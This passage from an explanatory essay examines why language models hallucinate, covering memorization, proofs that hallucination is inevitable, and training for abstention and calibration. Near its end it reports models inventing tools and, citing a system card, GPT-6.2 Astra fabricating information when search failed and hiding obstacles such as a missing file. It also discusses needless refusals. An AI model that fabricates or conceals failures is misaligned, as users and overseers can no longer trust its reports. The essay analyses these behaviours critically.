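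The evidence for this is weak. Forty attempts at four problems are much less informative than attempts at 40 different problems. When the researchers gave the successful network new sums with numbers up to 19, it got none right, so it had not learned addition in any broad sense. The training set had only 196 arithmetic problems, which the larger networks could easily memorize without finding a rule. Barron and White cite another study in which a similar network, trained on binary arithmetic, did learn to add and multiply numbers it had not seen.

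No single network both generalized well and misremembered the capitals. The smallest one solved the arithmetic problems missing from its training data only when it trained on arithmetic alone. When it trained on both tasks, it solved none of those problems and got fewer than half of all the arithmetic problems right. This is consistent with a limit on total capacity, but not with the idea that learning the rule made the network forget the facts.

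### Why memorizing rare cases can help

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorizing particular cases can also improve generalization. Suppose a program is learning to recognize birds, and its training pictures include only one bird of an unusual type. If the program has no other way to classify that type, it has to memorize the label of that picture, which helps it classify another bird of the same type later.

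Some examples are so rare that nothing like them will turn up again, so memorizing them is useless. But the program can't tell from one picture whether its type is merely uncommon or almost unique, so it has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the uncommon ones. In a numerical example, Feldman draws 50,000 training examples from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the roughly 15% it could have achieved.

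Some practical evidence supports this. Feldman reports tests of a training method that protects privacy by limiting how much a network can memorize about any one example. With this method, accuracy at reading house numbers from photographs fell from 92.8% to 82.7%. The method also interferes with training in other ways, so limited memorization may not explain the whole drop. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them.

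Feldman's argument applies to rare cases that resemble future ones, not to arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. A model that forgets such a fact loses only that fact and can generalize as well as before. These facts do compete for space in the model, but a developer can relieve the competition by adding parameters, repeating the facts in training or keeping them outside the model.

### Looking facts up

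A model that can search documents or the web does not have to store every fact in its parameters. Guo and Li point out that the memory limit then no longer applies. This resembles the brain's division between a fast store for details and a slower one for patterns.

Search works very well for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search, in its slower "thinking" mode, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the test's answer key is probably wrong, so little room for improvement remains. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from a broader set of tests by Google. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on factual questions without search and 73.2% on tasks with it, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The tasks with search differed from those without it, so the gaps do not measure the effect of search alone.

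Fan and colleagues designed a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another language model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation, in place of a human user. In law, medicine and research, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the sources. The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true. In programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions.

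Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's in thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. But rates rose slightly in some subjects, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude in programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law.

The figures for the research questions show which errors search removed:

| Model | Faulty reference, no search | Faulty reference, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
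|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 7% | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28% | 6% | 74% | 52% |

With search, the models usually cited a real paper but often attributed something to it that it did not contain. This was partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Fan and colleagues expect better tools and more checking to reduce these errors. Within a conversation, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones.

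Models can also lose track of information they have already seen. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests them in chess games, simple grid worlds and computer terminals, where the researchers know what is true at each moment. The leading models were nearly perfect at reporting what was in view, but made errors about earlier observations and about what an action would cause. Guo and Li's limit does not explain the errors about earlier observations, because the models had seen that information in the same session and did not need to store it in their parameters.

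## What the proofs that hallucination is inevitable establish

The memory limit concerns only arbitrary facts, but some researchers argue more broadly that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its size, design or training data. Their proofs are mathematically sound, but "must hallucinate" could mean that a model gets a large share of its users' questions wrong, that it gets a single question wrong that nobody will ever ask, or that it fails only in some imaginary world.

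### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a procedure that takes any text and always finishes with an answer. They imagine a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if it gives any other answer to even one question.

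Suppose there are only three models and three questions, and all the answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The correct answers come from adding 1 to the numbers on the diagonal (4, 5 and 9), so Model A is wrong about question 1, Model B about question 2 and Model C about question 3. The same method works for an endless list of models, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training, because the list of questions is also endless. The method produces more errors if the correct answer to question 10 differs from the answers of all the first ten models, and the same rule applies to every other question. The tenth model is then wrong about question 10 and every later question.

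The argument starts with a list of models and then defines the correct answers as ones the models do not give. If question 1 is "What is 2+2?" and Model A outputs 4, the correct answer is defined to be 5. The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is some world in which they all fail. It does not show that they all fail in ours, and it gives no error rate because it does not account for how often people ask each question.

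Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. That step requires real questions whose correct answers a model cannot produce, and they give some examples. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For 30 letters there are more than a billion strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so any practical model eventually fails. But the model could truthfully reply that the list is too long. Under their definition this reply would still be a hallucination, since only the full list is correct. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world."

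The theorem also has little to do with generalization. It applies to Kalai and colleagues' program with a calculator and a database, which learns nothing. Xu and colleagues note that their theorem for all computable models does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a search engine.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from the proof that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. That may be sensible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect users to notice the errors that remain.

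### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth about which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. They then prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made arbitrarily small.

Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users would see one only about once in a million questions.

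Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible truth and every distribution of questions. It assumes that there are enough training examples, that they come from the same distribution as users' questions, and that their answers are all acceptable. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores the answers to short questions in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, the stored answers cover nearly every short question that users ask, and users rarely ask long ones.

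The data needed may be far more than anyone could collect. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that no other method could do much better without assumptions about the truth. If the answer to one question provides no information about any other, a learner can only memorize the answers.

For the same reason, neither theorem can show whether generalizing makes hallucination unavoidable. Both allow the truth to be completely arbitrary, in which case there is nothing to generalize. Suzuki and colleagues do achieve their narrower aim of showing that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors chatbots make in practice. They attribute those errors to the data or the training method, which leaves open whether developers could fix them with the data they have.

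### Guessing new members of an unknown set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a setting in which a learner does have something to generalize from. An adversary secretly chooses an infinite set from a list that the learner knows. The paper calls these sets languages because they are meant to be sets of text strings, but sets of numbers work just as well. The adversary reveals the members one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each one, the learner names a new number that it hopes is in the set. It gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

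Suppose the learner knows that the set consists of evenly spaced numbers that go on forever, plus a few strays. The true set is 10, 20, 30 and so on, with 3 and 47 as strays. The learner always takes the two largest numbers it has seen and continues with the same gap. If the adversary starts with 3 and 47, the learner guesses 91, which is wrong. But the adversary eventually runs out of strays. Once the two largest numbers are, say, 60 and 80, the learner guesses 100 and never makes another mistake.

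Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method succeeds for every countable collection of infinite sets, meaning one whose sets can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The method works through the list in order, looking for candidates that contain every number seen so far and lie entirely inside all the earlier candidates that also do. It guesses from the latest such candidate it has found. The true set is somewhere on the list, and the examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain all of it. From then on, the true set passes the test, and any later candidate that passes must lie inside it, so every guess is right.

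This counts against the impossibility claim, that no system could have the successes of generalization without the errors. After some point, the learner stops making mistakes but keeps producing correct answers that nobody gave it. However, it may never be able to tell that it has reached that point, and for endless lists the theorem sets no limit on how long reaching it takes. The task is also easier than a chatbot's, because the learner can choose any correct number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts that the learner has to complete, but any valid continuation counts, including a vague but true one.

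### The price of covering everything

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, and it may end up producing only a small part of the true set. Researchers call this mode collapse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method must give up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid outputs, to stop making errors. Of the formal questions about hallucination, this is the closest to the question of whether generalization makes error unavoidable.

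A simple list of sets shows the difficulty. It contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and everything above it. Avoiding errors is easy, because any integer larger than those already seen must be in the set the examples come from. The difficulty comes from also requiring that the learner's range of possible outputs eventually become exactly the unseen members of that set, and stay that way.

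The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually settle on "0 and up", since that may be the true set. When it does, the adversary reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner settles on "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to settle, it fails on the set it was being shown. If it always settles, the adversary ends up revealing every integer, so the true set is all the integers and the learner has repeatedly left out infinitely many negative numbers. A learner that included all the integers from the start would avoid this failure, but it would produce invalid numbers whenever the set had a lowest member.

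*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that the same conflict arises in every non-identifiable collection, meaning one where no method can always work out the true set from its members alone. Most interesting collections are non-identifiable, including the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. The proof applies to any program that produces text piece by piece, as chatbots do, whether its examples are random or chosen by an adversary. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) identified a collection for which no generator of any kind can avoid the conflict. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) then extended this result to every non-identifiable collection.

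The second paper also considers a weaker requirement that lets the generator leave out any finite number of members. This helps with a few collections but not with the regular languages. It also doesn't help with the integers, where the generator would still leave out infinitely many members.

These theorems show that every generator fails on at least one set in such a collection, but it need not fail on all of them. For example, a generator that always covers all the integers is perfect if the true set is all the integers. Under the theorems' definitions, any possible error counts, however improbable. A model that gave one false sentence a probability of one in a trillion would count as hallucinating, and a model that could never produce one particular true sentence would count as lacking breadth. So the theorems support the claim that perfect coverage and perfect accuracy can conflict,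 but they do not show that a useful model has to make errors often.

### Learning from examples of errors

So far the learner has seen only valid examples, much as a base model learns from text that nobody has marked as true or false. Kalavasis and colleagues report in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if the learner also sees invalid examples, labelled as such, it can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable collection.

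The learner can work through the list and choose the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far, a method that builds on a result Mark Gold proved in 1967. A wrong candidate must either leave out a valid number or include an invalid one, and a label will eventually reveal the mistake. In the integer example, a learner that knows 0 is in the set and −1 is not has found exactly where the set begins. If the learner sees only valid examples, nothing contradicts a candidate that is too large.

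Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people can mark some outputs as wrong. It is a good reason not to treat the impossibility result for valid examples as a limit on all training. But the guarantee requires every string to eventually get a correct label, and people rate only a tiny share of possible outputs, sometimes wrongly. Labels also help less with arbitrary facts, because learning that July 3 is not Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't help a model with anyone else's birthday.

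### How much breadth a generator has to give up

Later work measures how much a generator covers instead of requiring complete coverage. The table shows what a generator can achieve from valid examples alone if it must eventually stop making errors.

| What the generator must cover | For which countable collections this is possible |
|---|---|
| Some new valid strings, forever | All |
| Half of the valid strings, with unlimited time | All |
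| Any fixed share, with a deadline for each string | Not all |
| A fixed share of every large region | Not all |
| All but finitely many unseen strings, at one time | Only those that meet a restrictive condition |
| All unseen strings, at one time | Only identifiable ones |

The result in the second row comes from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the mathematician Fan Wei. They rank the valid strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and ask what share of the first n strings the generator ever produces as n grows. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), they showed that this share need not shrink to zero. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guaranteed share to one half.

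No method can guarantee more than half, because the generator gets credit only for strings that the adversary has not already shown, and the adversary can show about half of the true set first. This limit holds even if the generator knows the true set from the start, so uncertainty about the set does not cause it. By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the share that a generator can guarantee in the long run. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because the measure counts everything the generator produces over unlimited time. In the integer example, the learner can wait until it has seen −5 and then safely produce −4.

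When there are deadlines, waiting can reduce the share of strings a generator covers. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026), a string counts only if the generator produces it by a deadline that depends on the string's rank. For some collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors can be limited to a share of zero, however generous the deadlines. If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that falls towards zero, it can again cover half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank.

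Suppose each string is due by the step equal to the square of its rank, so the string ranked 1,000th is due by step 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, the error rate then has to stay above about 1 in 1,000 after a million steps and 1 in 10,000 after a hundred million. In this case breadth does require errors, but the minimum error rate keeps falling as the number of steps grows.

Allowing a generator more errors does not always guarantee that it produces a larger share of the valid strings. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but not at a lower one. They also construct a collection that a generator can handle with only finitely many errors, but for which no amount of hallucination guarantees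 that it produces more than a zero share of the valid strings.

A generator can also cover a good share overall and still leave gaps, such as a topic it never covers. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require a generator to cover a share of every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed share can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the collection, and one generator can achieve the best result for every possible target. If the strings are arranged in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, a generator that does best for one target may have to do worse for another, so a developer would have to decide which possible truths matter most.

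### Errors in an open world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) argues that hallucination is a by-product of generalization. The first premise is that a language model learns a mapping from inputs to outputs from a finite number of examples, so it has to generalize to inputs it has not seen. The second is that the world is open, with no limit on the times, places and tasks a system may face, so the future may not match the past. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same time every day, expects to be fed on the day of its slaughter.

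Xu distinguishes hallucinations that are false memories, in which a model's output contradicts its training data, from those that are false generalizations, in which a model extends a pattern to a new case where it does not hold. Developers could in principle correct false memories, and Xu considers only false generalizations inevitable.

The premises are plausible, but they show only that no generalization is guaranteed to be right. They don't establish what share will be wrong. Over an unlimited range of tasks, some errors are almost certain, and their number depends on how regular the world is. Xu also appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than another across all possible problems. But if all possible futures were equally likely, nobody could generalize from experience at all, and Xu accepts that the real world is more stable than that.

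A model can generalize wrongly without presenting the result as true. Xu uses this distinction against the diagonal proofs, pointing out that a model could avoid many "inevitable" errors by saying "I don't know." Yet Xu rejects that remedy for an open world, because a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and that x×2=x+x should be able to work out 1×2. This is a good reason not to abstain on every new question, but a model could still answer 1×2 and abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday.

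Xu replies, correctly, that a program trained to detect errors would also have to generalize, so it would make mistakes too. But an imperfect check can still be worth having. When Kalai and colleagues checked GPT-5's answers by asking each question twice, they removed far more of its wrong answers than of its correct ones.

Xu then compares hallucinations to human illusions and concludes that people should tolerate the hallucinations as a normal result of how these systems work. One example is Edward Adelson's checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to lie in a shadow. The comparison fits some hallucinations quite well, because allowing for shadows usually helps people judge surfaces correctly, just as a common association usually helps a model answer correctly. It fits an invented birthday such as July 3 badly, because there is no generally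 reliable rule for inferring a stranger's birthday from their name.

Even where the comparison fits, it gives only limited support for tolerating hallucination. People who know about the illusion still see two different greys, but they can stop saying that the squares differ and check with a light meter. Similarly, we might accept that a model will produce some false candidates and still expect it not to assert them. The consequences of an error also matter, since a false idea in a brainstorming session may do no harm, while an invented court case can lead to a fine.

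Another of Xu's examples is the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. But Xu classes this as false memorization, which developers could in principle correct in a model, so the example is a poor reason to tolerate a model's errors. Xu also grants that in restricted domains, more data and careful training can often make hallucinations rare or negligible. For the remaining errors in open-ended work, Xu recommends building systems whose mistakes people can understand, which would at least make them easier to catch.

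## Whether models can be trained to hold back what they do not know

Even if a language model will always produce some false candidate answers, training might teach it not to assert them. This requires some way to distinguish the model's guesses from its knowledge. The model also has to learn to act on the difference without withholding answers it has correctly inferred.

### Signals that a model is guessing

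In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when someone asks it about a person. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. Some features are active by default and push the model towards declining to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that switch these off, and the model answers that Jordan plays basketball. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin leaves the refusal features on, and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

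This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that other people had written. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't identify his papers. This would also fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models hallucinate more about real but obscure works than about invented ones.

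*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes similar features in a small Google model. Ferrando and colleagues had shown that strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it didn't. They found the features in the base model, but the same features also influenced refusals in the version trained for chat. Post-training therefore seems to have connected "I don't know" to a signal the model had already learned from ordinary text.

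The signal is imperfect because it seems to reflect whether the model has an answer rather than whether that answer is right. In Arabic, the Google model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features affected this false answer just as it did true ones.

A model's answers can also reveal that it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this kind of disagreement into a number. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's in Paris" do when the question is where the Louvre is. The semantic entropy is then

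entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and the other two each say something different, it is 0.92. Ten different birthdays give 3.32. A developer can choose a level above which the model withholds its answer. Grouping by meaning matters because a model can express a fact it knows well in many ways, which a simple comparison of the words would mistake for uncertainty.

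Like the simpler check of asking a question twice, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time.

### Errors that rephrasing does not fix

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors are this persistent. They took factual questions that two small models had answered wrongly and varied the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the answers. When the instructions were only to give an answer, 62% of the questions got a right answer under at least one variation. For another 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. The researchers call only these persistent errors "confabulation", though the wrong answer may change from one attempt to the next.

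They then added an instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the questions, and cases in which the model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. This suggests that, for most of these errors, the models had some usable signal that they lacked the answer but did not use it until instructed to.

The drop overstates how often the models would abstain in ordinary use, because Kim and colleagues reclassified a question if the model expressed doubt even once under any variation. It also doesn't measure how often the models would withhold correct answers. The researchers classified only questions that the model had first got wrong, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything under the new instruction would have done at least as well.

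The 62% also warrants some caution, because Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under even one wording as evidence that the model can access the fact. The Gemma model answered the median question correctly under only 17% of the rephrasings, and the Llama model under only 13%. Some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses, especially where there are only a few plausible answers.

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Among those that rely on signs of uncertainty, methods that read the model's internal activity were best at detecting persistent errors. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting errors that rephrasing could fix. Once the models could answer "I don't know", the uncertainty-based methods missed half of the persistent errors that remained. Those answers had replaced the errors that were easiest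 to catch, and most of the errors left showed no sign of uncertainty.

These methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model had already admitted doubt, so a detector can look effective while mainly flagging answers that would mislead nobody. The researchers surveyed 24 people who had written papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 agreed that such answers should be kept separate from hallucinations, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

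### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

Reports of falling hallucination rates are hard to compare, because some count wrong answers as a share of all questions and others as a share of the questions a model failed to get right. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
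|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 50% |

Model B gives half as many false answers as Model A, but its rate on the second measure is two and a half times as high. This is because Model B answers all but ten of the questions correctly, and it guesses on five of those ten instead of abstaining. A user can estimate from the first measure how often a model will give false answers to questions like these, and from the second how often it will guess when it doesn't know the answer.

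The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the second measure in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. By this definition, Kalai and colleagues' check of asking each question twice would have cut GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA from about 86% to 24%. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%.

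*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes another result that looks different under each definition. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of all questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. Its wrong answers made up 18% of the questions it didn't get right and 27% of those it answered.

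### Teaching abstention by example

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples. A developer asks it many questions, finds out which ones it gets wrong, and trains it to say "I don't know" to those and answer the rest. The examples have to fit each model, since a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. *R-Tuning* (2024) used this approach and reported that the tendency to decline carried over to tasks outside the training examples.

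*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives figures on the drawbacks of such training. It tested search agents, models that look things up before answering, on three sets of questions. Some agents learned from examples of good behaviour, a varying share of which were refusals. Others learned through reinforcement learning, with a varying share of unanswerable practice questions. The table gives averages across the three sets, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from the total.

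| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no refusals | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Examples, 10% refusals | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% |
| Examples, 20% refusals | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Examples, 30% refusals | 50.5% | 38.8% | 10.7% |
| Reinforcement, all questions answerable | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| Reinforcement, 10% unanswerable | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% |
| Reinforcement, 20% unanswerable | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
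| Reinforcement, 30% unanswerable | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% |

When 10% of the examples were refusals, wrong answers fell by about ten percentage points and right answers by only half a point. If the agent had declined the same number of questions at random, right answers would have fallen by about six points and wrong answers by about five. So almost all the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. This is the best trade-off in the table for a user who would accept a modest improvement, although the paper treats training by example as a failure because adding more refusals did not make the agents decline more.

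Reinforcement learning produced many more refusals, but these increasingly replaced right answers as well as wrong ones. Raising the share of unanswerable questions from 10% to 20% cut wrong answers by about 17 points and right answers by six. Raising it from 20% to 30% cut wrong answers by 11 points and right answers by 12. This pattern makes sense if an agent first gives up its worst guesses and then has to choose among answers that are harder to tell apart.

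These figures support premise 4 of the argument against training hallucination away, since holding back more false answers eventually meant holding back more correct ones. The size of that loss depends on how far the training goes. The hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it would not show the loss, because it would fall from 99% to 25% across the four reinforcement rows even though the last agent answers far fewer questions correctly than the first. Each row is a separately trained agent, so differences of a point or so may be chance.

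### Rewarding honesty about uncertainty

Developers can change the reward as well as the practice questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning for factual questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, as most tests do. A method called TruthRL (2025) gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. The rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests sets the same penalty for wrong answers when the confidence threshold is 50%. In its developers' experiments, TruthRL led to fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning, both with and without retrieved documents.

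A model can also give an answer and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to

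p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its uncertainty accurately. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.24 if it is 95%. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns close to zero if the stated confidence is near zero, and about −0.8 if it is 90%.

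The first term rewards the model for giving the answer most likely to be right. It also rewards the model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration alone does not require. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right. If it reports 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25 per question. If it reports 100% for the answers it gets right and 0% for the rest, it is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.5.

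Damani and colleagues reported that RLCR made models much better calibrated than ordinary reinforcement learning did, with no real loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The model still answers every question, so the training doesn't force it to discard correct answers. A user who ignores answers below 70% confidence will still lose some correct ones, but can choose a different threshold for each task.

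### Measuring needless refusals

A model that declines a question may be unable to answer it or may just be too cautious. To count the refusals that come from too much caution, researchers have to find out which questions the model can otherwise answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this for small models that answer from retrieved documents. It first identifies the questions that a model answers correctly under a baseline instruction, then counts how often the model declines them under a new one. The paper calls this the false abstention cost.

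The paper also counts how often a model answers when the documents are misleading and it should abstain. Even a correct answer counts as a failure, because the aim is to test whether the model detects unreliable information. That is reasonable for a test of caution, but a model may answer correctly by using what it learned in training and rejecting the documents, and a user would probably want that answer. The paper therefore reports such cases separately.

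A model may also refuse a question for reasons other than ignorance, such as when its developer has forbidden it to discuss explosives. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates these refusals from abstentions due to a lack of knowledge, and it reports useful and unnecessary abstentions separately. Without such distinctions, a developer could reduce the hallucination rate by making a model refuse more questions in general.

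### Training that makes models guess more

Post-training can also make models abstain less often. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), earlier research consistently found that models trained to be helpful tend to attempt an answer even when a question has none. It also cites AbstentionBench, which tested models on many kinds of unanswerable questions and found that further training in reasoning made them worse at abstaining.

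Like Kalai and colleagues, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) blames tests that give no credit for abstaining. If developers also use such a test as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model learns to guess.

The paper cites *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), in which Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made a model more likely to call software tools that didn't exist or didn't suit the task. The training didn't involve tools, but every problem had an answer, so the model never needed to stop and report that it couldn't proceed. *R-Tuning* found that a tendency to decline can spread to new tasks, and this result shows that the opposite tendency, to keep going, can spread too.

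The reward is probably not the only cause. Yin and colleagues saw a similar increase when they used worked examples instead of rewards to teach the model to reason, and even when they had it think step by step before acting. Long reasoning may itself make a model more likely to act instead of admitting that it can't.

Successive commercial models show the same kind of shift. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers, so Mythos 5 had evidently been declining some questions that its successor could answer. But it also gave more wrong answers, and its net accuracy was slightly lower, which suggests that the extra wrong answers at least cancelled out the extra right ones.

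### The newest models on factual questions

AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult questions, scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When it appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

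Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon, but also more wrong. It answers 68% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 46 means that it gets about 22% wrong. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
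| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

For every 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Someone who could easily check the answers might prefer Fable, but Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Some other Gemini models have even lower rates, including Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

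Hallucination rates in OpenAI's recent models fell and then rose. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If it gets two-thirds of the questions right, it gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining third, or about 20% of all questions.

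The rise extended beyond questions about facts. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Geek Park (极客公园), cites figures from OpenAI's system card. When a search tool failed, GPT-6.2 Astra made up information in 23.0% of cases, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. When it met an obstacle such as a missing file, it concealed the problem in 22.3% of cases, up from 11.1%. A search tool that returns an error is a much clearer sign of missing information than a faint memory of someone's name, so these failures look more like a failure to act on a strong signal of ignorance than the result of a weak one.

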